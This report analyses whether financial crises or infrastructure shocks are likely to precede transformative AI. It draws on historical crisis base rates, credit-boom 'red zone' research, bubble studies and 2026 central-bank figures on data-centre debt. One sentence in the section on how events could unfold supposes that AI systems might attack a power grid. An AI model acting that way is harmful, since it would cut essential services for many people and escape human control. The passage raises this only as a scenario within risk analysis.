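# Financial and infrastructure shocks before transformative AI: forecasting the order and setting priorities

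## What is being compared, and why the order matters

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that would affect the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The companies working towards it depend on lenders, power grids and a small number of chip factories, any of which can fail. A shock is a sudden financial or infrastructure disruption large enough to change what governments and firms do for a year or more. One could come before transformative AI, and policymakers, funders and researchers would then have to deal with the shock first and AI afterwards, possibly with less money and public trust than they had expected. The order became a more pressing question in October 2026, when investors began selling off AI shares and debt.

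People use "transformative AI" for things that may arrive decades apart, and "crash" for anything from a bad month on the stock market to the failure of a banking system. A claim about which comes first is of little use unless someone can check afterwards whether each event happened.

### Transformative AI and its stand-ins

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered this definition imagined something far too small. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded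 history, and the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. By that standard, a large and profitable AI industry would not be enough to make AI transformative.

Nobody could say in which month such a change happened, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version. One of its tests is whether AI can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of a human worker, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. He conceded that this still leaves room for judgement. The test also measures what AI can do, so AI could pass it before employers had changed much.

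Most forecasters use narrower milestones as proxies for transformative AI. One is the automated coder, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Project members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030, respectively, meaning the dates by which each thinks there is an even chance that this will have happened. An automated coder would transform one occupation. It might also speed up AI research enough to transform the rest of the economy soon afterward, but that requires a separate forecast. The project also forecasts a much more demanding milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

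On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, the common stand-in is "general AI", and it comes in two strengths. The weaker version began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single system that can:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation;
- score at least 90% on a set of language puzzles;
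- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

A system could do all four without visibly affecting the economy. The stronger version, Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires more, including passing a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning and having enough skill with robots to assemble a detailed model car. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves a February 2026 copy of that page, with a median forecast of April 2033.

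Other forecasters ask when AI could do nearly all paid work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, gives two results from the same 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart even though an occupation consists of tasks, and Sarma and colleagues count this among the framing effects that make such surveys hard to interpret.

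The order can depend on which milestone stands in for transformative AI. If a banking crisis began in 2035 and each AI milestone arrived on its median forecast date, the crisis would come after the automated coder and the stronger Metaculus version of general AI. It would come twelve years before machines outperform humans at every task, and 81 years before full automation of labour.

A shock can also come partway through AI's arrival. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, firms use it widely, and it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. AI may spread faster, because companies can deliver software over the internet almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Even so, a financial crisis could strike after the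 first automated coder but before most of the economy has felt any effect. Whether AI or the shock came first would then depend on which stage counts as AI's arrival.

These published forecasts also assume that no serious shock interrupts AI development. The AI Futures Project clarified in its August 2026 update that its forecasts hold only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the survey behind the 2047 figure, includes the condition that science continues "undisrupted". Anyone who compares these forecasts with the odds of a financial crisis, without allowing for the delay a crisis might cause, will put AI too early.

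### Financial and infrastructure events, with thresholds

The three financial events differ mainly in who bears the loss. In a market correction, shareholders lose money. In a recession, firms sell less and workers lose jobs. In a financial crisis, the losses reach banks and other lenders, who then stop lending even to sound borrowers. One event can lead to another, most easily when investors have bought shares or built data centres with borrowed money, but many corrections end without a recession or a financial crisis. Infrastructure shocks differ in whether people can wait for repairs or have to reorganise their lives and businesses around the loss.

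| Event | It has happened when |
|---|---|
| Market correction | A country's main share index closes at least 10% below its last peak |
| Recession | In the United States, the National Bureau of Economic Research declares one; elsewhere, output after inflation falls for two quarters running |
| Financial crisis | Within twelve months, lenders that hold at least a fifth of all loans to a country's households and firms fail or take emergency public capital, and the total of such loans shrinks |
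| Regional outage of days | At least one million people in one region lose electricity, water or communications for 48 hours or more |
| Loss of essential supply lasting months | For 90 days running, at least ten million people get less than half their normal electricity, water, fuel or communications, or world deliveries of advanced chips stay below half their normal level |

The exact thresholds are conventions. The loan threshold could be a sixth of all loans instead of a fifth, as long as people who disagree beforehand can agree afterwards on what happened. Historians of banking crises use different thresholds, so their base rates (how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable past cases) apply only roughly here.

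For example, the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and two other sizeable American banks in the spring of 2023 fall well short of a financial crisis, because together the banks held only a few per cent of the country's bank assets. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 hit tens of millions of people, but it does not count as a regional outage of days because power was back within about a day.

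A correction or an outage of a few days is not usually a shock in the sense defined above, because governments and firms soon go back to what they were doing. A financial crisis or a months-long loss of supply almost always is. Recessions vary, so each has to be judged by its effect on budgets and investment. The threshold for a shock matters as much to the comparison as the choice of AI milestone. Share prices fall by 10% every few years, so if corrections count, the shock will nearly always come first and the comparison will be of little use.

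### How the two can fall out

In one case, the shock comes first and derails AI, meaning that it delays transformative AI past a stated year. For example, a crisis in 2029 that delayed transformative AI from 2032 to 2036 would count as derailment if the stated year were 2035, but not if it were 2040. Sarma and colleagues include tighter credit among the plausible causes of another AI winter, a long period of slow research and scarce funding. However, they largely assume that investment and progress will continue, and do not examine the alternative in detail.

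The shock may also come first and barely affect AI. Leicht argues for this outcome in *Bubble Politics*, a policy essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. He expects a bursting bubble to lower the leading developers' valuations and reduce their supply of computing power. But he thinks they would keep going, because investors had mostly committed the money for the next few years of construction and because many of the researchers care more about the mission than the pay. He gives no figures for these commitments, and investors may be unable to keep them if their own finances weaken. His argument also applies only to a fall in the markets, not to a long loss of electricity or chips, which would stop the machines themselves.

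If transformative AI comes first, any later shock would hit an economy that AI had already changed, so the historical record would be a poor guide to how often crises happen or how much harm they do.

Finally, AI may cause the shock. AI systems might attack a power grid, or the debts that financed the data centres might bankrupt the lenders. AI's success can also do damage because, as Leicht points out, investors have placed bets on AI that cannot all pay off. Some have bet that a few countries will run AI for everyone else, and others that each country will build its own computing capacity. As it becomes clear which will happen, holders of the losing bets will sell, even if AI is improving quickly.

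This last case overlaps with the others, because AI that is far from transformative can still cause a crisis. If several large lenders failed in 2028 because of data-centre loans, AI would have caused a shock that still came before transformative AI. Order and cause therefore need recording separately.

Forecasters on Metaculus already treat shocks as relevant to when general AI will arrive. The February 2026 page in Longterm Wiki lists factors that users had voted important. A war between China and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had 83 votes. Strong US government regulation had 50, and a loss of funding after an AI bubble bursts had 14. The votes measure how much attention users gave each factor, not how likely it is.

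### Why the order matters

If a shock comes first, it can use up resources that people will need for dealing with AI, most obviously public money. A government that has just rescued its banks or rebuilt its grid has less money left for testing AI systems or helping workers whom AI displaces. It also has less attention left for AI, since ministers and legislators can deal with only a few large matters in a year.

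Lost credibility is a less obvious effect, and it is central to Leicht's case. People who work on policy for the most advanced AI have built their reputations on saying that AI will be bigger than most policymakers expect. He thinks many policymakers would take a market crash as proof that these experts were wrong, even if AI was still improving as fast as before. Measures against catastrophic risks would lose credibility too, because the case for them often depends on the most optimistic forecasts of AI progress. Opponents of AI subsidies, including environmental groups and trade unions, would gain a new argument, and a populist politician might find it easy to dismiss expert warnings. Leicht made these predictions before the sell-off of late 2026, so they rest on his view of how politicians behave and are not evidence of how they reacted.

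A market crash could also reduce funding for AI safety research, because some of its largest donors hold shares in technology companies or stakes in AI companies. If those holdings lose value, the donors have less to give, and the organisations they support may have to drop projects just when the crash has made the work harder to defend.

A shock can also help by opening a policy window, a short period in which measures that were politically impossible become possible. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and in July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote financial regulation and would have had little chance before the crisis. Leicht allows that even the bursting of an AI bubble might be useful, because it could stop debate about AI from following the latest product, as it now tends to. In his view, that focus hides some of the largest risks,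 such as those from systems that companies use only internally.

If AI comes first, the priorities change. Plans for AI that were waiting for a calmer time or a larger budget would be too late, and money set aside for an ordinary recession might be needed for a kind of disruption that nobody designed it for. But knowing the probability of each order does not settle what to do. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help in judging whether a given action would change that chance. Governments, for example, plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

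### Turning a probability into a yearly rate

Forecasters give probabilities over different periods, such as by 2030 for one event and within a decade for another. Converting these probabilities to hazard rates makes them easier to compare. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

The simplest assumption is that the rate stays the same every year. Call it *h*. The chance of getting through *T* years without the event is then e^(−*hT*), where e is about 2.718, and the chance *p* that the event happens at some point in those years is 1 − e^(−*hT*). Solving for *h* gives:

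*h* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose someone gives a financial crisis a 20% chance over five years. Then *h* = −ln(0.8) / 5, or about 4.5% a year. Dividing 20% by five gives 4%, which is slightly too low because the first crisis can happen in a given year only if there was none in the earlier years. The same rate gives a 36% chance over ten years, not 40%.

At this invented rate, the chance that the shock comes first also depends heavily on which AI milestone is used. Counting from late 2026, a shock with a 4.5% annual rate has about a 7% chance of arriving before mid-2028, the earlier of the two medians for an automated coder. The chance rises to about 25% before April 2033, about 60% before 2047, and 98% before 2116. These figures treat each AI date as fixed, but forecasters consider the dates uncertain, so a proper calculation has to let both the shock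 date and the AI date vary.

A constant rate is convenient but suits AI badly. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The first figure implies a rate of about 27% a year. But if the automated coder has not arrived by 2030, his figures imply only about 14% a year for the next five years. This fall is reasonable, since a long wait would suggest some obstacle that forecasters had missed. For financial crises, the rate may instead rise during a boom, as lenders take more risk, so an average over many decades can be too low for the years that matter most.

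## Estimating the chance of a financial crisis from history

The simplest estimate is a base rate, which is the number of financial crises that began in a group of countries over a period, divided by the number of country-years (one country for one year). The rate depends on how a crisis is defined and on which countries and years are included.

### Counting past crises

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) counted crises in 42 countries between 1950 and 2016, relying mainly on a list by Baron, Verner and Xiong. That list includes an event if bank shares fall more than 30% from their peak while banks fail in large numbers, or if short-term lenders pull their money out of the banks in a panic. By this list, a crisis began in 4.0% of country-years.

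Two other lists give lower annual rates for the parts of the sample they cover. Reinhart and Rogoff's gives 3.6%, and Jordà, Schularick and Taylor's gives 2.6%. Over five years, the three rates imply a chance of about 18%, 17% and 13%, respectively.

Some of the gap arises because the lists cover different countries and years. On the 858 country-years that all three cover, the rates are 3.5%, 3.0% and 2.8%. The rest comes from different judgements about how to count crises. Baron, Verner and Xiong list three British crises in the period, beginning in 1973, 1991 and 2008, while Reinhart and Rogoff add two more, in 1984 and 1995. In several European countries, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor treat the crash of 2008 and the euro crisis of 2010 to 2011 as one event, which Baron, Verner and Xiong count as two.

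Crises that affect at least a fifth of all lending are probably rarer than the published rates from any of these lists imply.

### Credit booms and the red zone

An average over 66 years gives the same chance of a crisis in a quiet year as at the height of a boom. Greenwood and colleagues used a simple test to tell the two apart. A country is in the "red zone" if, over the past three years, its borrowing has grown faster than in 80% of country-years in the sample and its asset prices have grown faster than in two-thirds of them.

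The test has separate cutoffs for businesses and households. For businesses, the cutoffs are a rise in debt of about 9% of gross domestic product (GDP) and a rise in share prices of about 30% after inflation. For households, they are a rise in debt of 7.6% of GDP and a rise in house prices of about 14% after inflation.

| Chance that a crisis begins within | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
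|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 13% | 27% | 45% | 48% |
| Household red zone | 14% | 26% | 37% | 41% |
| Middling growth in business debt and share prices | 5% | 7% | 8% | 10% |

Greenwood and colleagues sum this up as a chance of about 40% within three years in the red zone, against about 7% in normal times, when neither borrowing nor asset prices have grown unusually fast. The formula for hazard rates turns these into yearly figures:

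- red zone: −ln(1 − 0.40) / 3, or about 17% a year;
- normal times: −ln(1 − 0.07) / 3, or about 2.4% a year.

The risk in a red zone is thus about seven times the normal risk, but it does not stay that high. In the business red zone, the chance of a crisis is 13% in the first year. For countries that have so far avoided a crisis, it is about 15% in the second year, 25% in the third and only 5% in the fourth. Applying 17% a year for a decade would give an 82% chance of a crisis, which these data do not support.

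After a steep rise in share prices, a crisis followed within three years in 45% of cases where business debt had also grown rapidly, compared with 11% where debt had grown at a middling rate. Whether the United States now meets the test therefore depends on how much companies have borrowed to build data centres, as well as on the price of AI shares.

Crises can also spread between countries. In 2007, Germany was far from the red zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. When Greenwood and colleagues included this global share in their calculation, Germany's estimated chance of a crisis within three years was 37%, and a crisis began there in 2008.

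Of the 50 crises in the sample, 32 came within three years of a business or household red zone, so the test missed more than a third. It also gave many false alarms, since no crisis followed within three years in 41 of the 75 country-years in the business red zone. A looser "yellow zone", with lower cutoffs, catches 41 of the 50 crises, but a crisis follows only a fifth of its warnings. When both businesses and households were in the red zone, a crisis followed in 15 of 19 cases. That rate is high, but it comes from very few episodes, most of them well known, such as Japan in 1988 and 1989 and Spain before 2008.

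The sample also has fewer independent cases than it appears to. Denmark was in the business red zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and had one crisis, in 2008, which counts as a correct warning for each of the three years. Many countries in the sample went through the same crash in 2008.

Because the cutoffs come from the whole sample, someone applying the test in 1990 could not have known them. Greenwood and colleagues therefore recalculated the cutoffs each year using only earlier data. With this change, the red zone's extra risk of a crisis over three years fell from 38 to 34 percentage points for businesses, and from 30 to 24 for households. Ending the analysis in 2000, before the global crash, left the business result almost unchanged. These checks are reassuring, although the household test gave no useful warning in the small sample of developing countries.

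Greenwood and colleagues argue that ignoring every warning of a 40% chance of crisis makes sense only if acting on a false alarm costs far more than failing to act on a true one. They assumed that a crisis costs about one and a half years of national output, spread over the years after it, and found that output grew at close to its usual pace after false alarms.

### Bubbles after major innovations

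New technologies are a second group of comparison cases. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined the shares of companies that brought to market 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It defined a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a decline, and tested for one after each innovation went on sale. According to Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*, the paper found bubbles in about 73% of cases, or roughly 37 of the 51. The bubbles were larger when the public was more aware of the innovation, and by that measure AI is a strong candidate for a large one.

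The figure is limited as a forecast because it has no time period attached, so nobody can turn it into a yearly rate. It also depends on which innovations are counted. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles*, a 2014 version of the work, covers 16 "epochal" innovations instead of 51 major ones. Innovations that came to nothing are unlikely to appear on either list, and nobody can say how often investors lost money on them.

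*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) provides the better evidence for a boom already under way. It covers American share prices from 1926 to 2014 and identifies 40 cases in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. It counts a crash if the industry's shares fell by 40% or more from a peak within the next two years.

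Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed and 19 did not. The chance of a crash depended heavily on how far prices had risen:

| Rise over two years, before and after subtracting the market's return | Crash within two years |
|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% |
| At least 50% | 20% |
| At least 100% | 53% |
| At least 150% | 80% |

Results from other countries were similar but less extreme. Of 107 sectors that had doubled, 53 crashed, as did 67% of those that had risen by 150%. The normal crash rate in those countries was also higher, at 24%.

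Fama was right that investors who bought after a doubling did not, on average, do worse than the market over the next two years, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. Crashes were more likely when volatility had increased, when companies were issuing many new shares, when the rise had accelerated, and when young companies had outpaced old ones. Sales growth did not help to predict which industries would crash in the American data, so rising revenue is weak evidence that a boom is safe.

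The 80% figure is based on only 15 cases, and the cases overlap. Software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as four rises in the late 1990s, though all were part of the dot-com boom. Automobiles, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities were all part of the boom of 1929. Greenwood, Shleifer and You adjusted their statistical tests for this overlap, but the forty industries still contain far fewer than forty independent booms.

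Even if AI shares were certain to crash, a financial crisis might not follow. When a company sells shares to pay for new factories, its shareholders have accepted the risk, and nobody defaults if the shares become worthless. Lenders suffer mainly when the company has borrowed the money instead. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), the publisher's announcement of the innovation study, points out that innovating companies may be able to sell shares on better terms during a bubble.

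The technology boom of the late 1990s comes closest to a test of this. The share of countries in the business red zone surged between 1997 and 1999, as it had in the 1980s and would again before 2008. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that this period produced false alarms and no correct warnings. Sweden, for instance, was in the business red zone in 1998, but its next crisis came ten years later. This gives some reason to expect a figure below the 40% average for the next technology boom, though one episode cannot overturn that average.

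### Perez's theory of technology and crashes

The economist Carlota Perez treats a crash as a normal stage in the arrival of any great technology. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she divides each technological revolution into an installation period and a deployment period. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) says each period lasts 20 to 30 years.

In Perez's theory, investors pour money into start-ups and new infrastructure during installation, and many bet on rising prices instead of profits. This creates a bubble. When it bursts, a period of stagnation follows, which Perez calls the turning point. Governments then regulate finance and steer money towards practical uses (Technology Magazine, *What Is Carlota Perez's Deployment Framework?*, 2026). During deployment, established companies spread the technology through the economy and pay for it mainly from sales to customers.

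In this account, the crash must be severe because it has to take control of investment away from speculators. Buteau, in *Lessons from Carlota Perez*, quotes Perez as saying that the collapse has to be "disastrous enough" for everyone to see that the stock market no longer drives growth.

If she is right, a crash before AI spreads through the economy is close to certain. But the theory is based on few cases. Orange Pill Wiki's *Technological Revolutions Framework*, an unsigned summary, lists five revolutions. The industrial revolution began in 1771, the age of railways and steam power in 1829, that of electricity and steel in 1875, that of mass production and oil in 1908, and that of information technology in 1971. The last is unfinished, so there are four complete cases.

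Finding a crash in all four cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. If crises arrive at random at the post-war rate of 4% a year, the chance of at least one in any given 30-year period is about 70%. If a crash at any point in such a period can count as the turning point, the chance that all four revolutions would have one by luck is about a quarter. This test is rough because crises may have been more or less common before 1950. Counting ordinary stock market crashes as well would make a lucky match even more likely.

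Perez can also move the dates. Her book presented the dot-com crash of 2000 as the turning point for information technology. By March 2019, according to the technology newsletter Stratechery, she had extended that turning point to include the recession after 2008. In a message the newsletter reproduces, she compared the present to the 1930s and wrote that there had been two frenzies and no golden age yet. A turning point that lasts from 2000 to 2019 or later is almost as long as a whole installation period. If any crash that doesn't bring on a golden age can count as too mild, or as only the first half of the turning point, no sequence of events would prove the theory wrong.

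It is unclear where AI would fit in this theory. In the 2019 message, Perez named AI among the technologies of the existing information revolution, so a crash in AI shares would be a late part of that revolution's turning point. If AI instead begins a sixth revolution, its crash might not be due for 20 years or more. Either way, the theory supports the modest lesson that a crash need not stop a technology from spreading, but it does not give the probability of a crash in any particular year.

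### What option prices imply

Historical rates come from other countries and decades, but option prices show what investors will pay today for protection against a market fall. Forecasters can use these prices to calculate an implied chance of a crash.

A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price on a fixed date. It becomes valuable if the share falls below that price.

This example uses invented prices. A share trades at $100. An option to sell it for $50 in a year's time costs $2.17, and an option to sell it for $49 costs $2.00. An investor buys the first option and sells the second, for a net cost of 17 cents. If the share ends the year at $49 or less, the investor receives $1, because the first option pays $1 more than the investor owes on the second. If it ends above $50, the investor receives nothing. Leaving interest aside, 17 cents is a fair price if the chance of receiving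 the dollar is about 17%, so the option prices imply a chance of about 17% that the share will lose half its value.

Traders often skip this step and quote implied volatility, the size of the yearly price swings that would justify an option's price. The example corresponds to about 60% a year. A standard formula then gives the chance of any fall, but it works badly for rare events. With volatility of 20%, closer to that of a broad share index, it puts the chance of losing half in a year at roughly one in 5,000. Investors usually pay much more for protection against such a fall than the formula would justify, so the prices of options that pay out only after such a fall are a better guide.

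Several things separate the implied chance from the real one:

- Investors will overpay for protection that pays out when everything else they own is losing value, just as householders overpay for fire insurance. The real chance is probably lower.
- The calculation covers only where the share ends the year. If prices move at random, the chance that the share in the example drops below $50 at some point is nearly twice as high.
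- Few people trade options so far below the current price. In the example, an error of one cent in either price moves the answer by a whole percentage point.

Option prices also reflect risks to share prices rather than to lenders. Options on bank shares are more relevant, but bank shares crash more often than crises occur. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues report 112 falls of more than 30% in bank shares in their sample, against 50 crises. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of a bank-share crash would overstate the chance of a crisis by a factor of two or more.

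### How rarely economists forecast recessions

Policymakers might prefer to wait until professional forecasters predict a downturn. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with the average forecast of private economists. It counted a recession as any calendar year in which national output fell, and found 153 in 1,306 country-years, or about 12%.

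In April of the year before the recession, the average forecast showed a fall in output in only 5 of the 153 cases. By October of the recession year itself, it showed a fall in 118. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) own forecasts were about as poor, missing 147 of the 153 recessions in April of the year before. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* reports a similar result for an older sample, in which forecasts missed 70 of 72 recessions.

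False alarms were rare. Private forecasters predicted only 13 recessions by the earlier April, and 5 of them happened. But recessions also followed in 148 of the 1,293 country-years for which they predicted growth, or 11.4%. The overall rate was 11.7%, so a forecast of growth gave almost no information about the risk of a recession.

Each forecaster was giving a single best guess for growth. An economist who sees a 30% chance of a recession will still usually forecast growth, and will be right more often than not. This is only a partial excuse, because An and colleagues found that forecasters noticed something was wrong but revised their figures too slowly and in small steps. Forecasters missed strong booms in the same way. Leaving out recessions that followed currency or debt crises made little difference, so unforeseeable crises of that kind do not explain the failure.

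A crisis probability estimated from past credit booms is therefore more useful than a consensus growth forecast for anyone preparing several years ahead. A growth forecast also doesn't give the chance of a financial crisis, since most recessions happen without one.

### Common errors

People often give the probability of one event when they mean another. The yearly rates differ widely:

| Event | Yearly rate |
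|---|---|
| Shares in one American industry fall by 40%, at any time | about 7.5% |
| The same, after those shares have doubled in two years | about 38% |
| A country's bank shares fall by more than 30% | 8.5% |
| A country's output falls over a calendar year | 12% |
| A financial crisis begins, averaged over all years | 2.6% to 4.0% |
| A financial crisis begins, in the red zone | about 17% |

Shares like Nvidia's crash about half the time after doubling, but that does not imply an even chance of a banking crisis, because a share crash (second row) and a banking crisis (fifth row) are different events. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value after 2000, and no banking crisis followed. The National Bureau of Economic Research declared a recession in 2001, but it would not count as one under An and colleagues' test because output for the whole year rose slightly.

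Another error is to choose the comparison cases after seeing how they ended. Railway shares in the 1840s, the market of 1929 and the dot-com boom come to mind because they collapsed. Few people remember American health-care shares, which more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year, on average, for another three years. Greenwood, Shleifer and You found such cases by setting a rule first and then including every industry that met it. The same error can affect the choice of a base rate. A forecaster who looks at the results before picking a group can put the chance of a crisis within three years anywhere from 7%, by calling the times normal, to 79%, by deciding that businesses and households are both overheating.

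Finally, people treat a warning sign as if it showed when a crisis will start. The economist Robert Shiller pointed out in December 1996 that American share prices were high, and they went on to double before they fell. German technology shares met the doubling test in March 1998 and peaked 23 months later. In the American industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average between the first warning and the peak. Credit warnings can come even earlier. The United States entered the household red zone in 2002, and its crisis began in 2007. Even when the chance of a crisis starting is 17% a year, about five years in six pass without one starting.

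## The AI investment boom and the sell-off of late 2026

Historically, the chance of a financial crisis in a given year has been about 17% in the "red zone", where borrowing and asset prices have both grown fast, and at most about 4% averaged over all years. AI share prices have clearly grown fast, but to choose between the two rates, a forecaster also needs to know how companies are paying for data centres and who would lose money if customers bought less AI than expected.

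### From earnings to borrowing

The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Their earnings used to cover most of their construction costs. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) thinks their strong cash flow limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026, according to 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's November *Financial Stability Report*.

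In 2026, most hyperscalers spent more on AI infrastructure than their operations brought in. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish account of the European Central Bank's (ECB's) November review, reports that they also sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market during the year.

Total borrowing for AI computing is larger, because developers and smaller cloud companies borrow too. According to Fed figures reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), new debt tied to advanced computing passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Its share of bond sales by non-financial companies with good credit ratings rose from under 6% to about 31%.

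Companies plan to spend much more. The ECB expects the large American technology companies to invest a total of $5.5 trillion by 2030, Vice-President Boris Vujčić said in a speech on 16 November (Realtid, *ECB varnar*). If earnings keep falling short of spending, lenders will increasingly influence how much gets built.

### One data-centre deal, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow the ECB's description of these deals, reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

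1. A hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease on a data centre that does not exist yet. It will pay $1.2 billion a year, or $18 billion in total, starting when the centre opens. Under American accounting rules, it records no debt until then.
2. A developer shows the lease to lenders. It puts in $1 billion of its own money and borrows $9 billion, on good terms because a company with a strong credit rating has promised the rent.
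3. Banks, bond investors and private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies) supply the $9 billion. At 6.5% interest, the developer owes them about $960 million a year for 15 years.
4. The centre opens. The hyperscaler pays its rent, and the developer passes most of it on to the lenders.

Until the data centre opens, the hyperscaler's promise is an off-balance-sheet commitment, a binding future payment that does not appear as debt in its accounts.

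If demand for AI disappoints, the hyperscaler still owes the rent. Its shareholders lose money because it is paying for computing capacity that earns little. As more data centres open, more of these leases appear on its balance sheet, and the ECB expects the company's credit ratings to suffer. The developer and the lenders still get paid, and a company with large earnings could keep paying for years.

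The lenders face more risk if the tenant is a young AI company without large earnings. If it stops paying rent, the developer loses its $1 billion and defaults. The lenders are left with a data centre when few companies want to rent one.

A richer company often guarantees some of the payments to reassure lenders. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a small advisory firm's study of company filings, describes a guarantee that the chipmaker Nvidia signed in August 2026 for an Ohio campus where OpenAI will be a tenant. Nvidia would owe up to $105 billion if tenants became insolvent or failed to pay. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins, and its limit falls over 20 years.

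Financially strong companies can use the same methods, as Meta did for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, owned 80% of the joint venture that built it, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds had an A+ rating and yielded 6.58%. Meta owes the rent and has guaranteed the buildings' value at the end of the lease. It has recorded no liability for that guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely.

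### Debts that outlast the chips

Chips account for most of a data centre's cost, and newer chips may soon make them obsolete. Fed Governor Michael Barr raised this concern in a speech on 16 November, which *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes at length.

Suppose $6 billion of the $10 billion in the example went on chips that are worth almost nothing after five years. The developer still owes nearly $7 billion, but the rest of the centre cost only $4 billion to build. If the tenant left then, selling the centre would not repay the lenders.

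Barr was also unsure who would use the substations and power lines. Some regions will need the extra electricity whatever happens to AI, but elsewhere the equipment could sit idle for years, like the "dark fibre" that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s.

Losses on these loans may come long after a fall in share prices, so a calm year after a crash would not prove that lenders were safe. The rating agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans that mature between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*.

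### Circular financing

Some of the demand for chips comes from companies that the chipmakers fund. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Barr said hyperscalers and chipmakers have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and young cloud companies.

If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends all of it on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and owns part of the developer, though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. The ECB argues that such deals inflate the revenue investors expect from both companies. The deals can also affect reported profits, since Alphabet and Amazon count gains on their stakes in Anthropic, an AI developer, as "other income".

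Barr considered these investments small compared with the investors' balance sheets but critical for the companies that receive them. Those companies will eventually have to replace the money with revenue from customers. If they can't, some of them might fail, though investors like Amazon or Nvidia would probably survive the loss.

Suppliers also guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies offer as security for loans. Used chips lose value when demand for new ones is weak, so a chipmaker is likely to owe lenders the most when its own sales are falling.

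### What the Fed and the ECB counted

The two central banks published several totals in November 2026, which measure different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $4 trillion | ECB: off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, mid-2026 |
| More than $3 trillion | Fed: leases that have not started, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven companies, mid-2026 |
| More than $1.1 trillion | Fed: outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing, all borrowers, October 2026 |
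| Close to $1 trillion | Fed: the largest American banks' exposure to technology companies and AI projects |
| About $800 billion | Fed: ordinary debt on the balance sheets of its seven companies |

These figures can't be meaningfully added together, because one data centre can appear in several rows. In the example above, the Fed's $3 trillion would include the $18 billion of rent until the centre opened. The $1.1 trillion would include any bonds the developer sold to pay for construction, and the $1 trillion would include any bank loan to the developer.

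The Fed's seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The ECB added Anthropic to the same seven and used a different method. Including Anthropic probably raises the total considerably, because AI developers rent a lot of computing capacity. It may also double-count some of that capacity, since Anthropic commits to paying cloud companies such as Amazon and Alphabet, which in turn commit to paying their own suppliers.

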